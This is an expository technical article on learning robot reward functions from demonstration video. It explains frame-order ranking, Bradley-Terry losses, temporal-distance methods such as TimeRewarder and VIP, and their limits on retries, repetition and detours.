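# Learning reward functions from demonstration video: frame order and binary success signals

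## Reward functions, and what a demonstration video contains

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to act by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function. Someone has to supply this rule, which for most physical tasks means writing code to measure how well the task is going. Such code is slow to write and easy to get wrong.

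Over the past decade researchers, most of them in robotics, have looked for ways to learn the reward function instead. One easily collected source of data is video of a person or a robot doing the task well. The methods rely mainly on the order of the frames in such a video and a yes-or-no judgement of whether the task was completed.

### Opening a drawer

Take a robot arm in front of a closed drawer. Several times a second it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and sends out a motor command. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the one into the other. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

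G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In practice, it encourages the agent to earn rewards sooner. Suppose the arm earns 1 when the drawer is open and nothing before that. With γ = 0.99, opening the drawer in 15 steps gives a return of 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, while taking 17 steps gives 0.84. With γ = 0, only the next step counts, so the agent gains nothing by reaching for a handle it cannot yet touch. With γ = 1, the return is the same whether the agent opens the drawer now or later. The value function gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy. A state with the gripper already around the handle has a higher value than one with the gripper across the table, because the reward is fewer steps away.

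A reward of 1 for an open drawer and 0 otherwise is sparse. It matches the designer's goal exactly, but it is hard to learn from. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that all unsuccessful attempts earn the same total. An arm that hooked the handle and slipped gets the same zero as one that never came near the drawer. The agent therefore has no signal to improve on until it opens the drawer by luck, and then it still has to work out which of its movements mattered.

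A dense reward gives the agent information on most steps. For the drawer, a designer might write a reward like the one below, where d is the distance from the gripper to the handle and x is how far the drawer is open, both in metres. The term "done" is 1 once x reaches 0.36 (90% of a 40-centimetre drawer) and 0 before that. The episode ends when "done" becomes 1.

r = −1·d + 5·x + 10·done

| Term | Measurement it needs | Choices it leaves to the designer |
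|---|---|---|
| −1·d | Positions of gripper and handle, the second from an object tracker | A distance measure; a weight |
| 5·x | Displacement of the drawer, from a tracker or a sensor | A weight |
| 10·done | The same displacement | A threshold; the size of the bonus |

This reward has a serious flaw. Suppose the arm pulls the drawer out 35 centimetres and stops with its gripper on the handle. It now earns 1.75 per step for standing still. Pulling the drawer one more centimetre would earn 1.8 plus the bonus, or 11.8 in total, and end the episode. Standing still for seven steps earns more than that, even after discounting at 0.99. The best policy under this reward therefore holds the drawer just short of open for as long as time allows. Murphy describes the same mistake in football, where an agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

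Published drawer rewards avoid this problem, but they require detailed design. The one in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) has ten terms and is based on changes in distance and displacement rather than their current size. It has separate terms for approaching the handle, gripping it, pulling, letting go and drawing the arm back, and penalties for grabbing the wrong handle, letting it slip and moving the robot's base (with a weight of 0.004). *ManiSkill* (2021), a set of simulated manipulation tasks, splits its drawer reward into three stages, the third of which penalises the drawer's speed so that the scene ends at rest. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a single arm, uses only two terms, for the handle's distance from its target and the hand's distance from the handle. Even this reward weights horizontal errors between hand and handle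 three times as heavily as vertical ones.

All of these rewards depend on the positions of objects. The expert-written drawer code that *Text2Reward* (2023) reproduces reads the handle's position, a cloud of points on its surface, and the drawer's joint position and speed directly from the simulator. These values can't be read out this way in a real kitchen. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) therefore trained on the success signal alone instead of Meta-World's dense rewards, as a more realistic test.

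Even the success signal involves a design choice, because the benchmarks define an open drawer differently. Meta-World requires the handle to be within 3 centimetres of a target point. *ManiSkill2* (2023) requires the drawer to be motionless and at 90% of its range or more. The ten-term reward comes with a stricter test, which requires the drawer to be within 5 centimetres of its 45-centimetre target, the handle to be released, and the gripper to be within 15 centimetres of its resting position.

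Designers mostly choose reward terms and weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors explained how they had arrived at their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted weights or terms until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Meta-World shows how much these choices can affect results. Its first rewards were all adapted from one written for carrying an object past a wall, and on some tasks no amount of optimising them produced a policy that usually succeeded. The maintainers then wrote 50 mostly separate rewards, adding constraints to each until a standard algorithm could learn the task. In *Meta-World+* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues ran the same learning methods on the same tasks with both sets of rewards. One method's success rate on a ten-task suite was 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6%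 with the new.

Language models now write some reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the result, and notes that these rewards typically far outperform human-written ones. But the model usually starts from information about the environment, often its source code, and the reward it writes is still a program that takes measured quantities as input. Learning the reward from video can avoid the need for those measurements.

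### What is in the video, and what is not

A demonstration video of the drawer task contains images in a known order: a closed drawer, a hand approaching, a grip, a pull, and an open drawer. The demonstrator performs the task competently, and the last frames usually show it finished.

A demonstration video contains no actions. The motor commands are missing if a robot arm performed the task, and never existed if a person did. The video also contains no rewards or ratings, so nothing marks the moment of the grip as better than the moment before. It leaves out anything a camera cannot see, such as force. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched clips of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. On Meta-World, their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's own score. On Assistax, a suite of simulated care tasks such as scratching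 a patient's arm, where success depends on contact force, the correlation was 0.36. The study is small, with only two raters, but the direction of the result is hardly surprising.

A demonstration video records the order of its frames, which can be used to estimate their value. In a competent demonstration that ends in success, each frame is one step closer to the reward than the frame before, so its value should be higher. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe using frame order this way as the most common method of producing training labels for progress without human annotation. They note that it assumes progress keeps pace with time. This assumption fails when a demonstrator fumbles the handle and tries again.

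A success signal has to come from another source, such as a switch in the drawer frame, a simulator, a person watching, or a success classifier (a model trained to recognise the finished task). The end of the video helps a little because it usually shows an open drawer, but it provides no example of a drawer that someone tried and failed to open. According to Zhang and colleagues, a robot that receives only a success signal at the end of an attempt cannot learn from it whether a given movement advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work. Frame order provides information about the middle of the attempt, which is why so many systems use both.

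### Three neighbouring approaches

The most direct way to use a demonstration is to copy it by training a policy to output the expert's action in each situation. Someone must record those actions, usually by steering the robot remotely or moving its arm by hand. Video doesn't include them, and the field called imitation from observation studies how to learn without them. One family of methods trains a model to guess which action connects two successive frames, then trains the policy to copy the guesses. Another estimates the pose of a human hand and translates it into robot motion, which requires calibrated depth cameras and reliable pose detectors, according to *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024). A learned reward needs neither, because it scores the situations the robot gets into and the robot finds its own movements by practice. On a real arm, that practice means hours of wear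 and many failed attempts.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older idea, also produces a reward from demonstrations. It infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be the best choice. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had tasks like driving in mind, where a person can show the right trade-offs more easily than write them down. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. More demonstrations do not solve this problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows formally that if two rewards lead the assumed kind of expert to the same policy, no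 algorithm that learns from that policy can distinguish them. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), the usual response has been to add assumptions until only one reward is left. The assumption that later frames are better is another of this kind, and a fairly strong one.

The ambiguity may not matter much to someone who only wants a good policy, since any reward with the same best policies as the true one will do. Slow learning is the more pressing problem. Yang and colleagues argue that a reward can explain the expert's behaviour and still give a policy no guidance early in training, because it scores everything unlike the demonstration as about equally bad. They tested this on a real robot arm, using generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) as the baseline. GAIL trains a discriminator to tell the expert's states from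 the policy's own and rewards the policy for states that resemble the expert's. It managed reaching and simple pushing but failed to learn to open a drawer. With Yang and colleagues' own reward, which is close to GAIL's plus a term learned from frame order, the arm opened the drawer after 6,079 steps of practice. The experiment covered only one arm and six tasks, but it is a fairly direct test of their argument because the ordering term is the main difference between the two rewards.

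The third related method is learning from human comparisons, which is also used to train chatbots. People pick the better of two attempts, and a model learns a score that agrees with their choices. Frame ranking uses the same formula, the Bradley-Terry model, but takes its comparisons from timestamps instead of people, treating the later of two frames from the same video as the better one. This gives an almost unlimited number of comparisons, but they are narrower because timestamps don't show which of two failures is better, or that a gentle pull is preferable to a violent one, as a person's choices can.

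### From 2016 to 2026

Two lines of work on visual rewards followed within three years of GAIL (2016), and they match the two signals fairly well. One was self-supervised, meaning that the labels came from the video itself. Time-Contrastive Networks (Sermanet et al., 2018) learned a numerical description of images by contrasting different moments and, where several cameras were running, different views of the same moment. The robot then earned reward for keeping the descriptions of its own images close to those of a single demonstration as it went along. Yang and colleagues object that distance between these descriptions does not encode progress towards the goal, and that the robot has to keep in time with the demonstration. In their simulated tests, the method performed about as well as other baselines and worse than theirs.

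The other line of work used goal classifiers. VICE (Fu and colleagues, 2018) trained a classifier to recognise the expert's goal states and used its output as the reward. "End-to-end robotic reinforcement learning without reward engineering" (Singh and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to real robots and reduced the labelling by asking a person to label only the most informative states the robot had reached.

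Research on progress-based rewards grew quickly between 2021 and 2024. Lee and colleagues (2021) used the time elapsed in a demonstration to estimate how close the agent was to the goal, and rewarded it for getting closer. VIP (2023) learned a representation of images in which distance to a goal image reflects how reachable the goal is. Rank2Reward (2024) used only the order of the frames. Over the same years, general-purpose models trained on images and text became available, and the first reward methods built on them needed no robot training data. These methods took a model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a caption, and used the fit between the camera image and a phrase like "an open drawer" as the reward. RL-VLM-F (2024) used a vision-language model (VLM), a large model that takes images and text and outputs text, to pick the better of two images, and trained a reward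 on its choices.

Most systems from 2025 and 2026 are VLMs trained further to judge robots. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that build on CLIP or later models, and sorts them by what the output means: whether the task succeeded, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, what return to expect, or some mixture. A hand-built reward serves one task, but one of these models is meant to serve many, with the task given as a sentence or a picture. The training data has changed too. Between them, ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, RoboReward and Robometer, four of the recent models the paper discusses, use successful attempts as well as failed and half-finished ones, which a collection of good demonstrations does not contain.

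## Ranking frames by their order in time

A video with 100 frames contains 4,950 pairs of frames. Rank2Reward, the method that trained a real robot arm to open a drawer, learns a progress score using only the order of the frames in such pairs. Its full reward also includes a discriminator like GAIL's.

### From pairs of frames to a progress score

Yang and colleagues train a neural network that takes an image s and outputs a single number u(s), the utility of that image. Each training step draws two frames from the same video, treats the later one as the winner, and adjusts the network to make that result more likely. The probability comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two players. If frame i comes later than frame j, the probability that i wins is

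P(i beats j) = exp u(sᵢ) / (exp u(sᵢ) + exp u(sⱼ)) = σ(u(sᵢ) − u(sⱼ))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(u(sᵢ) − u(sⱼ))

Two frames with equal utilities have a loss of 0.69. If the later frame is ahead by 2, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises later frames and lowers earlier ones, and it makes the largest corrections where the network has the order wrong. (Readers who check the paper will find one formula in the text with the two frames swapped. The training objective has them the right way round.)

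To turn the utility into a measure of progress, Yang and colleagues compare each frame with the first frame of its video, s₀. The same formula gives σ(u(s) − u(s₀)). Only the difference between utilities matters, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, as *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) notes of the model in general. Yang and colleagues therefore set u(s₀) to 0, which leaves

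p(s) = σ(u(s))

The value p(s) is the probability that s shows progress over the start. The first frame scores 0.5, a frame with utility 1 scores 0.73, and a frame with utility 3 scores 0.95. The policy's reward is log p(s) plus the discriminator's term.

The zero point is only a convention, because no term in the loss enforces it. If the trained network outputs 0.7 for a closed drawer, p(s) starts at 0.67. The loss also never compares frames from different videos. If one demonstration starts with the gripper above the drawer and another with it across the table, the labels do not show which start is better. The two videos share a scale only because the same network scores both and tends to give similar images similar numbers.

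### Ranking whole attempts instead

The same formula can rank whole attempts at a task. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX, which starts from a set of mediocre demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It learns a reward r(s) whose sum over a better attempt exceeds its sum over a worse one:

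P(B beats A) = exp Σ r(s in B) / (exp Σ r(s in A) + exp Σ r(s in B))

Each side of the comparison is now a sum, so the network learns a reward that is added up over time. A frame utility is more like a value, because it rates a single moment by how far the task has progressed.

T-REX requires a ranked set of demonstrations that includes poor attempts as well as good ones. From the ranking, it can learn what makes one attempt better than another and extrapolate beyond the best demonstration. Its policies outscored the best demonstration on seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score on four of them. A reward learned by ranking frames of expert video can favor a policy that reaches the end sooner than the demonstrator did, but it contains no information about which ways of finishing are better.

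T-REX also uses time order. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained on short clips and required the clip from the better attempt to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. This worked better than choosing clips at random, probably in part because it favours rewards that rise as the game advances. They also tested T-REX without a ranking on three simulated walking and running tasks, by taking attempts from a learning agent's training and assuming that later ones were better. The resulting policies beat both of the imitation methods they were compared with in all but one setting.

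People can supply the comparisons instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's own attempts. The contractors could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say they could not compare them. With about an hour of this feedback per task, agents learned to do a backflip and to drive at the speed of surrounding traffic. Frame order would suit neither task, because a backflip ends in much the same pose as it began and keeping pace with traffic has no end point.

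### When value rises along a demonstration

Frame ranking makes sense as a reward only if later frames are better. To argue that they are, Yang and colleagues assume that the unknown true reward is above some small positive number in every state. They say this suggests that the value under the best policy rises along the trajectory.

Later states need not have higher value. If every state gives a reward of 1 forever and γ = 0.99, the value of every state is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, and it stays at 100 however long the agent acts. If the episode instead ends after ten steps, with no discounting, the value falls from 10 at the first step to 1 at the last.

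The actual condition is easy to derive for a world without chance. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

Vₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁

Solving for the next value gives Vₜ₊₁ = (Vₜ − rₜ)/γ. This is larger than Vₜ exactly when

rₜ < (1 − γ)Vₜ

The right-hand side is the constant reward per step that would add up to Vₜ. Value therefore rises as long as the agent receives less than this, with larger rewards still to come.

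A reward given only at the goal meets the condition. Until the drawer opens, the reward is 0 and the value is positive, so value rises at every step. A penalty of 1 for every step until the drawer opens also makes value rise, even though it violates Yang and colleagues' assumption at each of those steps.

Other sensible rewards do not meet this condition. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each of two apples it puts in a bowl, ten steps apart. The value is 1.90 just before the first apple lands, but falls to 0.91 on the next step, when the robot is halfway through the job. Frame ranking would instead score the later state higher.

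Random outcomes cause another problem, because the equation then holds only on average. Even if the demonstrator is perfect and the only reward is at the goal, the value falls when the handle slips.

The premise is therefore best understood as an assumption about the task and the video, which is reasonable when the task has a single goal and nothing goes wrong in the demonstration. The tasks in Yang and colleagues' experiments, such as opening drawers and pushing objects, mostly fit that description, so the gap in the argument probably did little harm there.

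### What the order leaves undetermined

Even correct labels determine only the order of the frames. Three frames from the drawer video, showing the drawer closed, the handle gripped and the drawer open, form three pairs. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the model gives the correct results probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, so the likelihood of all three labels is about 0.47. Utilities of 0, 3 and 6 raise it to about 0.91, and utilities of 0, 10 and 20 raise it to 0.9999. Scaling up correctly ordered utilities always increases the likelihood, so no finite set of utilities maximizes it.

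The same problem arises when statisticians rate players in sport. In a chess league, upsets determine the size of the gaps between ratings. If the stronger of two players wins 73% of their games, the best-fitting gap between them is 1. If a player never loses, the estimated rating goes to infinity, as *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) explains. Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates require that, for every division of the players into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. The frames of a single video fail this condition wherever the video is cut in two, because an earlier frame never beats a later one. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, report that the estimated probabilities in such cases can reach 0 or 1. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection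 condition fails*, gets a finite ranking by adding a penalty to the fit, but the size of the gaps then depends on the penalty.

Neural network training always stops at some point, so in practice the scale depends on choices such as the number of training steps and the penalty on large weights. Christiano and colleagues tuned their penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, and rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed mean and spread. Brown and colleagues divided each network's output by its standard deviation on the simulated robots and used a sigmoid on Atari. These steps make the rewards convenient for training, but they can't recover a scale that the labels don't contain. Timestamps never produce a tie, but human answers contain some information about scale because people disagree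 and call some pairs equal, both of which pull the scores closer together.

With many videos, a few pairs appear in the reverse order. If images of one kind come after images of another kind in nine pairs out of ten, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. This gap measures how consistently the demonstrators kept to the order, not how much work lies between the two stages.

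The scale matters when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose the gripper is on the handle and the arm can either hold on or give a hard tug. The tug opens the drawer 60% of the time and otherwise leaves the arm back at the start. If the start, the grip and the open drawer score 0, 0.5 and 1, the tug is worth 0.6 on average and beats holding on, which is worth 0.5. If they score 0, 0.9 and 1, their order is the same and the tug is still worth 0.6, but holding on is now better because it is worth 0.9.

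The same reversal can happen while a network trains. The table shows the progress score p(s) for three sets of utilities, each fitting better than the one above it.

| Utilities (closed, gripped, open) | Likelihood of the labels | Score for holding on | Average score for the tug | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.530 | Tug |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.47 | 0.731 | 0.728 | Hold on |
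| 0, 3, 6 | 0.91 | 0.953 | 0.799 | Hold on |

The better choice changes between the first row and the second, although the labels are identical. Taking the logarithm of each score, as Rank2Reward does, gives the same three results. This kind of reversal can also happen without chance, because a policy collects its reward at every step. Whether two steps in the middle state are worth more than one at the start and one at the end therefore depends on the scale.

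An advantage of ignoring scale is that the demonstrator's pace no longer matters. Many methods train a score to match the fraction of the video that has elapsed. *ProgressFlip* (2026) argues that this fails on long tasks, where some actions are harder or slower than others. One person may take ten seconds to grip the handle and one second to pull, and another may do the reverse, but their frames come in the same order. In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) likewise describe absolute progress scales as ambiguous across tasks and episodes, and reward an agent only for getting the order right.

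The order of frames in successful videos also gives no direct information about failed attempts. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which introduces a competing method, plots Rank2Reward's scores for one successful and one failed attempt on each of two tasks, and reports that the scores do not consistently distinguish success from failure. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four hand-picked attempts.

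### Stirring, balancing, retries and detours

Someone stirring a pot moves the spoon through the same positions repeatedly. In *Rethink Before You Execute*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of this repetition. They joined each video of a robot doing an easy task to a copy of itself played backwards, then trained a progress model to predict the fraction of the video elapsed. The model had trained normally on the original videos, but on the joined ones its predictions did not correlate with the labels. Ye and colleagues conclude that periodic tasks need to be treated differently, such as by scoring each cycle on its own scale from 0 to 1.

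Frame ranking would do no better on the joined videos. Any two positions appear equally often in either order, so the best fit gives every frame the same utility. In a video of real stirring, the order has a small bias. Suppose the spoon starts at the front of the pot and goes round ten times, with one frame at the front and one at the back on each turn. The back frame comes later in 55 of the 100 front-and-back pairs, so its best-fitting utility is 0.2 higher, only because the video began at the front. If the soup visibly thickens, the network may learn to use the thickening instead. Some repeated tasks have no such visible change. *TaskAnchor* (2026) includes one in which a robot must lift a block exactly three times, and the table looks much the same after each lift.

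Keeping a tray level is a physical version of the constant-reward example, since the robot does equally well at every moment and its value does not rise. Ranking by timestamp still labels each frame as better than the one before, and the network can only fit those labels by using irrelevant changes, such as a moving shadow. Allowing ties would remove the false labels but not solve the problem. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object to treating chronological order as progress. They have people label pairs of frames as progressing, regressing or stagnant, where stagnant includes waiting and idling. A perfectly steady tray would presumably get the same label as a robot doing nothing, because the notion of progress does not fit the task. It would be simpler to give a reward for each step that the tray stays level.

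Retries are a more common difficulty, since they occur in tasks that otherwise suit frame ranking, but their frequency depends on the task. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, marked every error, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object, in 3,156 robot recordings that all ended in success. They found 18 stretches of error in 1,953 demonstrations of parcel handling and 400 in 1,203 recordings of scanning and storing medicine bottles, or about one for every three bottle recordings. In 244 of the bottle recordings, a person stepped in to correct a policy acting on its own, so their error rate overstates how often human demonstrators make mistakes.

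The effect of a retry on frame ranking depends on whether the mistake looks like anything else in the video. If the arm pulls the drawer to 15 centimetres, loses its grip, lets the drawer slide back and pulls again, the video shows the drawer at 10, 15, 10 and 15 centimetres. The 15-centimetre frame is later in three of the four pairs that compare the two positions, so the majority still gives the right order. But an image of the gripper hanging beside the handle after a slip may appear only once. It comes after every frame of the first good grip and so ranks above all of them, which means a policy trained on the resulting score could gain by letting go of the handle.

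In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in existing progress models on four real-robot tasks, including opening a drawer. On clean successful videos, scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, had a correlation of 0.994 with frame order. Around retries, Robometer scored the state before the mistake above the state where the correction began in only 8.6% of comparisons. Near-perfect agreement with frame order is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect mistakes.

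Their remedy uses the same loss as frame ranking but changes some of the labels. A person marks the moment each correction begins, and frames shortly before and shortly after that moment are then ranked above the frames around it, whatever their timestamps. Away from retries, the model learns from the fraction of the video elapsed. With 30 annotated recordings per task, the model ranked the state before the mistake higher in 74% of comparisons. This partly tests what it was trained on, since the other models had no such annotations. Qin and colleagues ran a better test by using the scores to decide which parts of imperfect demonstrations a policy should copy. Average success was 41% with plain copying, 63% with scores from a conventional progress model, and 80% with scores from their model. On the drawer task, the figures were 10%, 40% and 60%, from 20 trials each.

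How the correction entered the training also mattered. When Qin and colleagues instead trained the model to match a progress curve with hand-drawn drops, it ranked the earlier state higher in only 49% of comparisons. For local mistakes, comparing pairs seems to work better than assigning numbers, if the labels are right.

The final case is a detour, where the agent has to move away from the goal to reach it. For example, an arm with a poor grip may need to back off and take hold again. Liang and colleagues point out that a score based on visual distance to the goal can treat this as a step backwards, while a score learned from time, as in frame ranking, can credit a demonstrator's detour whether or not it serves the task.

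Maksyuta and colleagues tested frame ranking on Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle game in which some levels require the player to back out of dead ends. Agents trained with an adapted version of Rank2Reward had a success rate of 0.60 on level 2, but 0.20 on level 4 and 0.13 on level 6, the two levels that need backtracking. The drop may have little to do with frame order, since agents rewarded only for finishing the level also did worse on those two levels, with success rates of 0.50, 0.07 and 0.20 on levels 2, 4 and 6. Maksyuta and colleagues' own method, which also learns only from the order of frames, reached 1.00, 0.72 and 0.32.

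## Measuring temporal distance and ordering shuffled frames

Frame ranking uses only the order of the frames, so its labels don't determine the size of the gaps between scores. A video also shows how many frames separate any two moments. Several methods train on this number, called the temporal distance, and under simple assumptions it gives the value function directly.

### From steps remaining to value

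Suppose the drawer will be open in n steps, the demonstrator takes the quickest route and nothing happens by chance. If every step before success costs 1 and there is no discounting, the value is

V = −n

If the only reward is 1 at success, the discounted value is

V = γⁿ

Discounting matters more here than the choice between a cost and a bonus. With discounting, the cost adds up to −(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = (γⁿ − 1)/(1 − γ), which is γⁿ shifted and scaled.

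| Steps remaining | Cost of 1 per step, no discounting | Reward of 1 at success, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 0.37 |
| 50 | −50 | 0.61 |
| 10 | −10 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both values rise as n falls, so sorting the frames by time also sorts them by value. The step count also gives the size of the differences between frames, which can settle the earlier choice between holding the handle and tugging it hard. A hard tug sends the arm back to the start 40% of the time and otherwise opens the drawer. If the start is 10 steps from an open drawer, an average of 4 steps remain after the tug. Tugging is therefore better than holding if the grip is 6 steps from an open drawer, but worse if the grip is 3 steps away.

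*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number of steps a demonstrator still needs is minus the undiscounted value of the demonstrator's own policy, if each step has a reward of −1. This holds even when the demonstrator acts suboptimally or has accidents, as real demonstrators do. The average step count does not determine the discounted value, though. If a state leads to success in 10 steps half the time and in 90 steps the other half, the average is 50 steps. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount factor of 0.99, discounting by that average gives 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61, but the true discounted value is 0.65.

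A poor demonstrator's value function can still be used to train a better policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a toy task in which a point has to reach a target, with a demonstrator that always visited five other places first. They rewarded a policy for reducing the predicted number of steps remaining, and it soon learned a nearly direct route. On a tabletop robot arm, using 10% more robot time to practice with this reward raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

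### How TimeRewarder learns distances

A count of steps remaining needs an end point. *TimeRewarder* instead trains a network to predict the distance between any two frames of the same video. For frames at positions u and v in a video of T frames, the label is

d = (v − u)/(T − 1)

In a drawer video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 21 to frame 61 is 0.4. If the network receives the same two frames in the opposite order, the label is −0.4.

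The reversed pairs partly make up for the lack of failures in the videos. A video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing when played in reverse, so the network learns to give closing a negative score. The paper calls this implicit negative sampling. Reversal also helps with pauses, because two identical frames are equally likely to appear in either order. The best prediction for them is therefore 0, so a robot that stands still should receive no reward. But reversed pairs cover only failures that look like a demonstration played backwards.

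During practice, the robot's reward at each step is the predicted distance from its previous frame to its current one, so the network has to be accurate for frames one step apart. Adjacent frames make up only 2% of the pairs in a 101-frame video. TimeRewarder therefore picks the gap between frames first, with probability inversely proportional to its size. This raises the share of adjacent pairs to 19% and leaves 13% for gaps of more than 50 frames.

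TimeRewarder divides the range of temporal distances, from −1 to 1, into 20 bins, and the network predicts a probability for each bin. The training label is two-hot, meaning that it splits its weight between the two bins nearest the true distance. Suppose the bins nearest zero are centred on −0.05 and 0.05. One step forward in the 101-frame video is a distance of 0.01, so the label puts 0.4 on the lower bin and 0.6 on the upper one, making the weighted average of their centres 0.01. Training reduces the cross-entropy between the label and the predicted probabilities. The reward is the prediction converted back to a single number.

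### Ten tasks and 200,000 interactions

The main experiment used ten Meta-World tasks, including opening a drawer, pulling a nut off a peg and pushing a kettle with a stick. Each task came with 100 videos of the benchmark's scripted controllers, and each policy learned from 200,000 interactions with the simulator. TimeRewarder reached nearly perfect success on nine of the ten tasks. It also learned fastest and had the highest final success rate on nine, compared with methods that included Rank2Reward and three that reward a policy for resembling the demonstrations.

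Two of those three methods match each attempt to the most similar demonstration, and they did badly. The experiment probably disadvantaged them, because it used a much wider range of starting positions than the benchmark's default. With the default range, according to *TimeRewarder*, these methods can succeed by matching images that look alike from the start. The wider range is closer to real use, where a robot seldom starts exactly where a demonstrator did.

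TimeRewarder also beat Meta-World's hand-designed dense reward on nine tasks. The paper attributes this to the hand-designed rewards often giving little feedback before the gripper touches anything. The result needs some caution because a budget of 200,000 interactions mainly tests how quickly a policy learns. It also depends heavily on which hand-written reward is used for comparison, as the large difference between Meta-World's old and new rewards shows. All these runs also added a success signal to the learned reward, and the paper reports no successes without that signal within the same budget.

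The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that all three training choices matter, although on different tasks.

| Change to the method | Tasks with the clearest losses | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| No reversed pairs | Pushing with a stick, basketball | The model counts failed grasps as partial success |
| No preference for short gaps | Pushing with a stick, opening a window | Small movements are harder to detect |
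| A single number instead of bins | Basketball, removing a nut | The model smooths over brief, decisive movements |

Three simpler or more familiar designs also did worse: predicting progress from one frame, measuring every distance from the first frame, and recovering the order of 32 shuffled frames. The number of bins made little difference.

A final experiment tested whether videos of people could replace videos of the robot. For each of three tasks, the researchers filmed 20 human demonstrations in a real-world copy of the scene. Rewards learned from only these videos, or from only one Meta-World video, gave low success rates, but training on both together worked much better. With 100 Meta-World videos, adding the human ones only made learning slightly faster. Human video therefore seems most useful when robot video is scarce, as long as training also includes at least one video from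 the robot's own setting.

### Distance to a goal image

VIP, an earlier method, measures an image's distance to a picture of the finished task. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained it on first-person videos of everyday activities. VIP treats the last frame of each clip as the goal and assumes a reward of −1 for every step before it. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists represents the discounted number of steps between the images. Training reduces the distance between the first frame and the goal, while a second term keeps each frame about one step further from the goal than the next frame.

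*TimeRewarder* includes a short proof that this does not fix the scale that frame ranking leaves open. If every frame in a simple chain of N steps has its correct discounted distance, and all the distances are multiplied by c, the loss in VIP's released code is 1 − cγᴺ, which keeps falling as c grows. The distances can therefore have the right proportions, but their overall size depends on when training stops, much like the utilities in frame ranking.

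VIP worked reasonably well despite this. Ma and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, without training it on any robot data. A planner that tried sequences of actions and kept those with the best VIP scores solved about 30% of the tasks. Letting the planner try more sequences raised this to 44%. With other image representations, a larger search often made the results worse, because the planner found sequences that scored well without completing the task.

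The model in *PROGRESSOR*, by Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, takes a start frame, a goal frame and the current frame. It predicts how far the current frame lies between the other two, as a fraction of the frames between them. The prediction is a bell curve, and the reward is its mean minus a penalty for uncertainty. While the policy practises, further training lowers the model's scores for the policy's frames to 0.9 times their current value, so that unfamiliar images do not score as highly as expert ones. This helped on most of six Meta-World tasks, but on the reaching task returns fell later in training. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to penalise a policy that already behaved like the expert.

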